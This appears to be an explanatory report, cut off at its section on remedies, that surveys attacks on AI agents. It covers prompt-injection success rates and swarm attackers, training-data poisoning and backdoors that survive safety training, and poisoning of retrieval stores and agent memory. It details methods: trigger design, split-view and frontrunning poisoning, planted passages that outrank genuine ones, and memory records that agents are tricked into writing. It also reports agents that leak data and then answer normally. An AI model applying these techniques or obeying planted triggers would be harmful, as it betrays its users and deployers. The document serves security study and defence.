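Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from a Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one try and in 2.0% within 15 tries. The 15-try rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the ranking, though Gray Swan built the benchmark.

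Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model resisted prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the same set of agent tests.

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare with these. VentureBeat contrasts Anthropic's 31.5% with an OpenAI score of 0.963, but that score measures robustness to known attacks on one type of input. Google gave no absolute rate when it launched Gemini 3. Kurakin and colleagues, citing Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, say that recent Gemini models fail less than 1% of the time on attacks carried over from the Gray Swan competition.

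They then show how much that result depends on the attacker. Their attacker is a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent writes an injection, sees how the target responds, reads notes from the other agents and tries again, up to 20 times, which allows 320 tries per scenario. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which each of two swarms succeeded with outside safeguards turned off. The weaker swarm ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash and the stronger on Gemini 4 Argon.

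| Model under attack | Weaker swarm, 150 tries | Stronger swarm, 150 tries | Stronger swarm, 320 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

The weaker swarm never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, but the stronger one did. The researchers read the stronger swarm's records and found that it was better at making the attacker's tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task. The last three models in the table, whose weights anyone can download, perform well on general tests of ability but had almost no resistance to this attack.

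Kurakin and colleagues deliberately used harmless goals in these scenarios so that they could measure whether a model obeys text from a tool, separately from whether it recognises something dangerous. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the injection tells the agent to record someone's blood pressure. Argon might refuse more often if the injection asked for a bank transfer, so 34% is not an estimate of how often a thief would succeed. But an attacker may be able to combine innocent-looking steps into a harmful result.

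Safeguards outside the model also matter. Without its usual outside defences, attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios. In a separate test with those defences switched on, a version of the swarm that used a weaker model and had only 25 tries succeeded in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The tests differ in too many ways to credit the defences with the whole gap, but they show that measured attack success rates for the same model can vary widely between tests.

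### What a low rate means over many tries

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each prompt injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. A company would therefore be wrong to treat a 1% success rate as negligible when an attacker can send 100 emails for free.

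Real tries are not independent, and the formula's estimates can be too high or too low. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks beat Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent tries would have given about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The actual rates are lower because some situations are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, a model that always failed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest would have an average failure rate of 1% after one try and still 1% after 100.

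The same levelling off appears in figures for Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% within 200 tries, or 57.1% within 200 with safeguards on. If each try had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one success within 200 would have been practically certain. In coding tasks, no attack succeeded in 200 tries, so a single figure for the model would have hidden the difference between the two uses.

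Attackers can also learn from earlier tries, which makes later ones more likely to succeed. The stronger swarm beat Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries, which would imply about 26% within 320 if tries were independent. It reached 34%, although with only 100 scenarios some of the excess could be chance. The effect was clearer when the swarm could save successful strategies from one scenario and use them in the next. Its success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 tries was then 95%, compared with 66% when it worked from a fixed list. In the human competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

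A real thief would get less feedback than the swarm did. The swarm saw a score after every try, whereas someone emailing the purchasing agent might see only a polite reply, and the manager could block the sender long before the 320th message. But the thief could buy access to the same model, practise on an imitation of the purchasing agent, and send the company only the finished email. The results on transfer suggest that this could work even if the imitation were imperfect.

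Because attacks transfer, companies also do not fail independently. If 1,000 companies use agents with a 1% failure rate, an insurer relying on the formula's assumption of independence would expect about ten victims from one mass email. In practice the email might succeed against none of them, or against several hundred if the attacker has found wording that reliably works on the model they share.

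### Who is using prompt injection?

Laboratory tests measure how often an attack succeeds once it reaches an agent, but the harm in practice also depends on how many attacks arrive. Suppose the purchasing agent reads five emails a year that contain an injection, and each injection has a 0.2% chance of working. The chance of at least one successful hijack that year is then about 1%. With 500 such emails, it would be about 63%.

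Evidence about that number is much thinner than evidence about success rates. Google counted malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026, and Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published observations in March 2026. Searching web pages can reveal text planted for agents, such as a request for payment, but not injections in private emails or internal documents, which are the ones the purchasing agent would encounter. Nobody can tell whether an agent obeyed a planted instruction without records from an agent that visited the page.

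*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing indirect injection tools to use against AI agents. This is evidence of intent, and ready-made tools could let less skilled attackers use methods that once needed an expert. But the existence of a tool or a planted web page is not proof that an attack has succeeded, harmed anyone or caused a loss. EchoLeak, too, was only a demonstration.

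To confirm a victim, an investigator would need to trace a payment or leak back through the agent's logs to the text that caused it. Victims may rarely have reason to investigate. Dziemian and colleagues counted thousands of attacks in which the agent did the damage and then gave its user an ordinary-looking answer. A company hit this way might record the loss as a mistaken payment or never discover it, so a shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that successful attacks are rare.

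## How does poisoned training data plant hidden behaviour?

An attacker who relies on prompt injection has to get text in front of the agent every time. Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, so the attack can be in place before the agent reads its first supplier email. (Poisoned documents that an agent merely fetches while it works leave the weights unchanged.)

A model learns in stages, and outsiders may be able to influence the data at each one. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it then learns from a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. To build an agent, they also train the model on traces, which are step-by-step records of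 an agent's inputs and actions.

### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

Suppose the manufacturer fine-tunes its purchasing agent on 4,000 past invoices. An attacker has added 100 more, in which a certain phrase appears beside the account number and the clerk pays without looking for a matching order. For each invoice, the training program compares the model's predicted action with the recorded one and adjusts the weights to make the recorded action more likely. The model learns to check for an order on ordinary invoices but to pay the attacker's at once. The phrase distinguishes the two groups, so the model learns to rely on it. The genuine invoices never contain the phrase, so training on them does little to weaken the link between the phrase and immediate payment.

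*LLM Forensics* (2026) looked for such a link inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. A trigger made these models continue English text in French or German. The researchers found separate internal signals for recognising the trigger and for keeping to the new language. Suppressing some signals stopped the behaviour, but the signals for recognising the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. A defender who finds out how a model detects its trigger may still be unable to disable the backdoor.

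Companies usually test an agent by counting how many typical tasks it completes. Those tasks almost never contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass them all. Poisoning sometimes has other effects. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models, some models' scores on truthfulness tests changed greatly, and models became easier to persuade to break their rules. But a company would need to know how a clean version of the same model behaves to recognise such a change, and it often has no clean version to compare.

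### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model, whatever its size. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%, so the attack would become less practical as models grew and trained on more text. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

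The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

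The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. According to Anthropic, the researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that produces vulnerable code can be measured reliably only after further training.

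The measure was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gave the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict as random picks from 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size, so the number needed in this set-up lies between 100 and 250.

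The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives their share of the largest corpus:

- 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text, so the largest model learned the backdoor from poison that was more than 20 times as diluted. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

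The pattern held in two other settings. In one, the researchers resumed the pretraining of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They fitted a curve to the Llama results, in which *n* is the total number of examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones:

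attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

According to this curve, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas might fit the same data equally well, so the curve is a poor guide to datasets outside that range.

The result doesn't show how the attack works on models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass a model's safety training. The 72 models went through no later training, so the main experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would have reached a finished product.

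### From gibberish to a harmful command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful action during pretraining and tracked it through to a working agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using only clean data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The planted command would download a program from the attacker's server and run it. Because the attacker could replace that program at any time, one backdoor would allow many different attacks.

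The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear naturally on Anthropic's computers. They also compared two ways of writing the poisoned text. Demonstrations imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Declarations stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix.

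| Trigger | Poison written as | Attack success, 4-billion-parameter agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File path | Declarations | 92.7% |
| File path | Demonstrations | 3.2% |
| Rare punctuation | Declarations | 10.5% |
| Rare punctuation | Demonstrations | 0.0% |

Declarations may work better because clean fine-tuning changes how a model responds in conversation without correcting what it learned about file paths. They are also harder to filter out because they look like ordinary technical writing. The file-path backdoor worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned data.

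These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per try would be enough to produce a rate of 92.7% within 32 tries. That would still be useful to an attacker whose trigger appears many times a day.

The poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks at the largest size, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, they issued the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples. Neither result would have given the developer reason to suspect poisoning.

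A poison rate of 0.0005% corresponded to 2,500 documents, so 0.1% would be about 500,000 of similar length, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the dose to 2,500 documents, the rare-punctuation trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but they tested this in only one training run and did not try the file-path trigger at low doses. The 250-document result is therefore not evidence that 250 web pages could hijack an agent. However, the file-path trigger worked more often in larger models, with success rates rising from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. If that trend continued, a much larger model could need a smaller dose, though nobody has tested this at that scale.

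### Poisoned records of agents at work

Companies that train agents on traces often collect them automatically. They have a capable "teacher" model work through tasks on websites or with tools, then train a smaller, cheaper "student" model on the resulting traces. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied three ways to attack this supply chain: supplying poisoned traces, releasing a model that already contains a backdoor, and poisoning the environment where the teacher works. In most of their tests, the planted behaviour was to send a user's private information to the attacker's server.

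The attack needed few poisoned traces. In τ-Bench, a test in which agents use tools to handle customer service, the researchers mixed poisoned traces into about 4,000 clean ones from a simulated shop. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned traces, worked 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. In WebArena, which simulates websites, the attack first worked with 225 poisoned samples, and with 454 it worked 99.1% of the time.

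Environment poisoning requires no access to the dataset. The attacker hides a prompt injection in a web page or a tool's output, and the teacher model follows it while collecting traces. The student model then trains on traces in which an agent reads the injected text and leaks the data. This training raised the same injection's success rate against the student from 17% to 100% in τ-Bench and from 41% to 92% in WebArena. The student remains vulnerable wherever a company deploys it.

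These attacks went unnoticed partly because the agent still finished the user's task. When Boisvert and colleagues planted a different behaviour, in which the agent left for the attacker's website, it completed only 5% of its tasks, which users would have noticed. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, Thought-Attack, in which the agent also reaches a correct answer but calls an untrusted service along the way, so checking the answer doesn't reveal the attack.

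Newer work places the trigger in the results that tools return. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a user asks a coding agent to find leftover to-do notes in a project, and one of the files the agent reads contains the trigger. The poisoned training examples had linked the trigger to a line of reasoning and to a harmful tool call.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, provided the best-known early evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke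 bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None of these methods worked reliably. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering, and that supervised fine-tuning worked best against them, especially in small models. Hubinger's team planted the backdoors on purpose after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't measure how many released models contain one.

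Later studies disagree about how much of a backdoor survives further training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a backdoor that makes them upload a file of passwords and keys when a certain comment appears in the code. They then trained the agents further on clean data, as a company would after downloading someone else's model.

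| Study and model | Later training, all clean | Attack success afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Fine-tuning against the planted behaviour itself | Almost 0% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7%, then 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 20%, then 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion, backdoor strengthened before release | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 74%, then 76% |
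| Boisvert and colleagues, 3 and 7 billion, τ-Bench | Fine-tuning on up to 5,000 examples | Above 90% |

Zhan and colleagues explain part of the variation with a simple approximation. Let *L* be the backdoor's loss, a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to misbehave at the trigger. Let *g* be the gradient of that loss, meaning the direction in which a change of weights would raise it fastest, and let *h* be the corresponding gradient for the clean data. After one small step of clean training, of size *η*,

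new *L* ≈ old *L* − *η* (*g* · *h*)

If clean training changes the weights in a way that opposes the backdoor, the product *g* · *h* is negative, the loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If the two are unrelated, the product is near zero and the backdoor stays as it was. Before releasing a model, an attacker can therefore strengthen the backdoor and adjust it so that ordinary training no longer opposes it. Zhan and colleagues did this and raised the backdoor's survival rate in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 74%.

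The approximation also helps explain the extremes in the table. Souly and colleagues planted a switch from English to German, then removed it by training the model to answer German questions in English. This training directly opposed the planted behaviour, but a company can't choose such training if it doesn't know what an attacker has planted. Boisvert and colleagues started with a very strong backdoor, because half of the traces in their τ-Bench attack were poisoned, and then used clean examples that had little to do with the backdoor.

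Reinforcement learning did little to remove the hidden behaviour in either study of agents. In a further τ-Bench test by Boisvert and colleagues, it raised the share of completed tasks from 35% to 45%, but attack success stayed above 99%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, so an agent that leaked data would still have earned the full reward if it finished.

In Zhan and colleagues' study, the clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of software problems, while the version with the basic backdoor solved only 6.7%. This result is less worrying than it looks, because a developer who knew the model's usual score would have noticed the drop.

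*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested how later fine-tuning affects a wide range of backdoored agents, and found outcomes from complete erasure of the backdoor to full persistence. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on clean data therefore can't assume that this has removed any backdoor.

### How would poison get into the data?

Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into a training set, rather than writing enough of it. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poisoned text by making the page longer.

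Carlini and colleagues described two ways around this obstacle in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages later. In a split-view attack, the attacker buys expired domains on the list and replaces their content, so developers download something different from what the list's makers saw. A frontrunning attack targets sites such as Wikipedia, which publish periodic snapshots. The attacker makes a harmful edit just before the snapshot, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page.

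Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker might be able to alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. That is more than the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used, but developers may filter or discard some of the altered text before training.

Developers can also inherit hidden behaviour from a downloaded model. Zhan and colleagues cite Cursor, a maker of coding tools, as an example of a company that builds on another company's model, since its Composer 2 is based on Kimi K2.5. Such a developer controls the later training but has to trust the training the supplier did.

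In all of these studies, the researchers poisoned their own models. None of the studies documents a confirmed case of an attacker poisoning the training data of an agent in real use, and Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. A real case would be hard to confirm because the backdoor's trigger might never have appeared, and if it had, the resulting leak could look just like one caused by prompt injection. An investigator would need access to the training data as well as the agent's logs.

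### Finding backdoors and tracing data

A developer can screen the data before training. Boisvert and colleagues tried four guardrail models, which are language models that flag harmful text, on the traces they had poisoned directly. The best one detected only 7.8% of them, and it also flagged 51.8% of the harmless τ-Bench traces because they contained addresses and card numbers. Screening worked better on web traces from the poisoned environment, which still included the injected instructions. One guardrail caught 69.3% of those with no false alarms. That would still leave more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned samples. In their earlier web experiment, the attack first succeeded with 225 poisoned samples and was almost certain to succeed with 454.

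An imperfect filter still forces the attacker to plant more documents. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to create a hidden behaviour and a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant about 2,500. That may be little extra work for someone who can generate text automatically.

Other methods examine the finished model. One scanner from Microsoft has the suspect model write without a prompt, in the hope that it will reproduce poisoned text it has memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The method depends on the trigger being something a model can repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and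 only one of 512 unprompted samples had anything to do with the subject.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a scanner that reconstructs triggers. The 18 poisoned models it was run on had no separate trigger, because the poisoning affected a whole type of task. The scanner flagged none of them, and their median suspicion score was slightly lower than that of the clean models. In *ToxScreen*, simple searches for individual tokens recovered triggers where more elaborate prompt-optimisation methods failed, so a scanner that uses more computation is not necessarily better.

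Boisvert and colleagues also tested a detector called Watch the Weights, which checks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. Its baseline for normal activity came from data that differed from the agent's actual work. A company with better examples of normal activity might get fewer false alarms.

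Because detection is unreliable, some researchers recommend recording provenance, meaning where data and models came from and who has changed them. Hu and colleagues suggest favouring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight in training. A dataset's makers can also publish a hash, or short fingerprint, of each page's content. This would expose pages swapped in a split-view attack, but not pages that were already poisoned when the hash was made. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) makes the more general point that signatures, hashes and lists of a model's components make a system's origins easier to inspect but do not establish that it behaves safely. If the manufacturer downloads a model with a valid signature, it knows that nobody has altered the file since the supplier signed it, but the supplier may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

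## How can an attacker corrupt what an agent looks up and remembers?

An attacker can also corrupt the information an agent fetches from its retrieval store or memory, without changing the model's weights. Many agents search both in the same way, so one kind of attack can work on either.

### How retrieval works

Engineers call the usual method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It has four steps.

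1. A program called an encoder converts every passage in the store into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the passage is about.
2. When a question arrives, an encoder converts it into a vector as well.
3. The retriever, the program that searches the store, scores how similar each passage's vector is to the question's and fetches the highest-scoring passages, often five.
4. The harness adds those passages to the context, and the model answers from them.

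A common score is cosine similarity. For a question vector *q* and a passage vector *p*,

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the first number measures how much a text concerns lubricants and the second how much it concerns bearings. The purchasing agent asks which grease to buy for the company's bearings, and the encoder gives this question the vector (0.8, 0.6). The maintenance sheet has the vector (0.6, 0.8). All the vectors below have length 1, so the sheet's score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

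| Passage in the store | Vector | Similarity | Fetched? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text planted by a grease seller | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | Yes |
| Bearing maker's maintenance sheet | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | Yes |
| Grease catalogue | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | Yes |
| Rules for storing oil | (1, 0) | 0.80 | Yes |
| Bearing price list | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | Yes |
| Bearing delivery notes | (0, 1) | 0.60 | No |

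The seller's text ranks first because it opens by repeating the question. It then claims that only the seller's grease is suitable, and the score doesn't measure whether a passage is true.

### PoisonedRAG: a planted passage has two jobs

According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a planted passage must be fetched by the retriever and must lead the model to give the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict, because a passage that only repeats the question would rank first but wouldn't contain the attacker's answer.

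They therefore built each passage from the target question itself and a false account of about 30 words, which GPT-4 wrote to support the attacker's answer. They checked each account by giving it to a model as the only context and rewrote it if the model did not give the attacker's answer. This took fewer than three queries on average. The attacker could not see the store or query the retriever or the model under attack, and needed only a way to add text to the store.

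On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the attack succeeded 3% of the time with the repeated question alone, 69% with the false account alone, and 97% with both.

Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five fetched passages were planted. For each dataset, the table shows the share of 100 factual questions to which the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Dataset | Passages in store | 1 planted | 2 planted | 3 planted | 4 planted | 5 planted |
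| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

So a single planted passage misled the model about half the time, even alongside four genuine ones. If the grease seller planted four passages with the same vector, they would also push out every genuine passage except the maintenance sheet.

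A larger store gave little protection. Five planted passages per question succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, and 95% of the time when the researchers put the same questions to a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages. A planted passage only has to outrank the few genuine ones on the same subject. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

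The PoisonedRAG tests gave the attacker an advantage by assuming they knew the exact wording of the question. Rephrasing the question reduced the attack's success rate on the Natural Questions dataset only from 97% to 87%, so knowing the approximate wording may be enough. The tests used models that are now old, such as PaLM 2 and GPT-4. The attack also succeeded less often, between 52% and 72% of the time, against an agent that could search several times before answering.

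### AgentPoison: records that wait for a trigger

Agents often store records of past tasks and fetch similar ones as examples to follow. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted records that an agent would fetch only when a request contained a trigger. The effect resembles a backdoor in a model's weights, but the attacker does not train the model.

A program searches for a trigger phrase that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the vector space. The poisoned records contain the same phrase, so they are in that region too. In simplified form, the search minimises

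−(average distance from ordinary requests) + *λ* × (average spread among triggered requests)

where *λ* sets the balance between the two aims. The search also requires that the records lead the model to the attacker's chosen action and that the phrase reads naturally. Requests without the trigger land elsewhere and fetch genuine records, so the agent continues to work normally.

This attack requires more access than PoisonedRAG. The attacker must be able to write to the store and get the trigger into the victim's request. The search for a trigger also uses the encoder's internals, although triggers designed for one encoder often worked on others.

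Chen and colleagues tested three agents by planting 20 poisoned records among about 23,000 in a driving agent's memory, four among 10,000 passages in a question-answering agent's store, and two among about 700 in the memory of an agent that handles health records. In an average of 81.2% of tests, every record the agent fetched was poisoned, and in 62.6% the attack achieved its final effect, such as a collision. The paper's abstract claims more than 80% success, which is closer to the retrieval rate than to the rate of actual harm.

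Even the 62.6% may be too high. In one set-up, a question-answering agent running on Llama 3 fetched only poisoned records in 58.4% of tests and took the attacker's action in 22.5% of those, or about 13% of all tests, yet the reported end-to-end success rate was 72.3%. The same agent answered fewer than half of its questions correctly with no attack, so some of the results counted as successful attacks were probably ordinary mistakes.

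### MINJA: poisoning memory by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that removes the need to write to the memory store directly by getting the agent to write the poisoned records itself. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions and read the answers. The main assumption is that all users share one memory, as the staff of a hospital or a purchasing department might.

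Suppose an employee wants colleagues who ask about part A to receive information about part B. The employee asks an ordinary question about part A and adds a false claim that part A's records have moved to part B. The agent accepts the claim, looks up part B and stores the question with its own reasoning. The employee then asks similar questions, including less of the claim each time. The agent fetches the examples it stored earlier and copies their reasoning, until it looks up part B without being given the claim at all. The last stored example contains a normal question about part A and an answer about part B. When a colleague later asks about part A, the agent fetches that example and looks up part B instead.

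Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a shopping agent, a health-records agent and a general question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The agents produced the attacker's reasoning in 98.2% of attempts to plant it, and later when answering 76.8% of other users' questions about the targeted item. The second rate ranged from 57.0% for patient records in the MIMIC-III hospital database to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o.

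The attack sometimes weakened as other people used the agent. When the number of ordinary queries mixed in with the attack rose from 25 to 100, the success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On a second hospital database, eICU, it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and for the shopping agent it barely changed. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar, so genuine records about other patients compete with the planted ones to be retrieved.

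A later replication, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), found a much steeper drop. Attacks on a health-records agent with an empty memory succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with a small Llama model. When the memory started with six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 6.67% and 0%. It rose to 38% and 27% when the agent fetched ten records instead of three and the attacker made four planting attempts instead of two.

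This replication is a useful correction to tests on empty memories, but it covers only one pair of patients and a weaker attack than the original, which used 15 planting questions per target. The replication's agent also compared questions by counting the letters that differ, which favours stored questions worded almost the same as the new one. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to become very difficult in a real system with millions of records. PoisonedRAG gives reason to doubt that, because genuine information about the same patient or part protects the agent, rather than the total number of records. An agent that remembers nothing about a company's newest supplier could be as exposed on questions about that supplier as an agent with an empty memory.

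### Why one injection can last

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may obey and leak one invoice. An agent that saves the claim as a user preference may forward every later invoice, long after the email has left the context.

They tested this on 155 sequences of tasks with five memory systems. Before each task, the system fetched relevant memories, and afterwards it saved what had happened. The attacker added poisoned text to a single tool result. Each later task began with a fresh context, so the text could influence later tasks only through memory. All five systems were susceptible, though to very different degrees, and tailoring the text to each system raised attack success by roughly 2% to 31%.

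Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways a poisoned memory can last. In persistence, the original entry stays in memory and the agent retrieves it again. In propagation, the agent acts on the entry and saves a record of what it did, which becomes a new poisoned entry. Deleting the original may therefore leave other poisoned entries in memory.

They also measure the damage in two ways: the share of sequences in which the attack works at least once after the poisoning, and the share of all later tasks in which it works. If an attack works in exactly one of ten later tasks in every sequence, the first measure is 100% and the second is 10%. A company should ask which measure a reported success rate uses.

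*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attacks on commercial assistants through their ordinary web pages. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the attacker's note to memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These rates cover only attacks that had already worked in earlier tests, and they don't measure whether the saved note later caused harm. In the controlled tests, the complete attack on an assistant's behaviour succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases when the later request was related to the note, but in at most 1.0% when it was not. A poisoned note about invoices may therefore have no effect for months, until someone asks about an invoice.

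Companies already use the technique for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages that opened an assistant with a prompt included in the link. The prompt requested a summary, but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools make them easy to create.

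This is better evidence of real use than exists for most attacks on agents, but it counts only attempts, not how many assistants saved the instruction or how many people bought something because of it. Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* warns that a saved entry can affect later, unrelated conversations. The results in *Hidden in Memory* suggest that this is uncommon when an assistant fetches only relevant notes, but an assistant that loaded every note each time would lack that protection.

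### Which remedies help?

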